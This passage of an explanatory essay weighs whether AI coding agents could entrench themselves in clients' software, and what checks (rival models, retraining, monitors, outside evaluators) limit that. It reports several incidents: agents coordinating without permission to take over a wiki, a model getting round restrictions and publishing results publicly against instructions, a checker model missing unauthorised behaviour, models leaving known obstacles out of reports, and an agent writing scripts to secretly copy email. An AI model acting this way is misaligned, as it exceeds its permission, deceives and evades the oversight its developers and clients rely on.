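An agent trying to make a program depend on it would have to pursue that aim through hundreds of separate jobs. Many sessions begin with no memory of earlier ones, and one session may have no reason to help the next. These are good reasons to doubt an elaborate long-term plan, but they are weaker than they were a year ago, because agents have since worked together without permission. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI calling its models "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several systems. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that agents coordinated on public message boards. Still, cooperating on a test is much less demanding than steering a client's software for years.

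Sessions that share a habit can also make an agent harder to replace without cooperating. Suppose an agent makes 500 changes a year, and each has a 2 per cent chance of adding a needless convention that other models find confusing. The program gains about ten such conventions a year, even though no session has information about the others.

Rival models offer a second protection, since they can inspect the code and may be able to replace it. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, had Claude Code write a new coding agent from a 926-word description. The new agent then wrote a correct version of itself from the same description. Monperrus concludes that the description is what needs preserving, since agents can produce the code again. If so, a tangled program is only a temporary problem. But 926 words would hardly cover the parcel company's hundreds of odd rules, and a firm that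 never wrote its rules down has nothing to rebuild from. Inspection by AI isn't fully reliable either. In one of the incidents Financiarul describes, the AI model that checked an agent's answers didn't consistently flag its unauthorised behaviour.

Finally, a developer can retrain its model, which no client can do to a contractor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, used only inside the company, that kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. In one case it published its results on a public site despite an instruction to share them only internally. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long jobs, and added a monitor that can stop the model. OpenAI then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious recurrence.

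Retraining can fix only problems that the developer has noticed. OpenAI did not discover three of the four June incidents in Financiarul's report until August or September. Its newer GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Training can also have side effects. According to Hindustan Times, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them, and OpenAI suspected that the cause might be training meant to protect models from hidden instructions.

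A client can't check any of this for itself, so it has to rely on the developer or on outsiders with access. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims they will assess, including claims about whether models have tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use.
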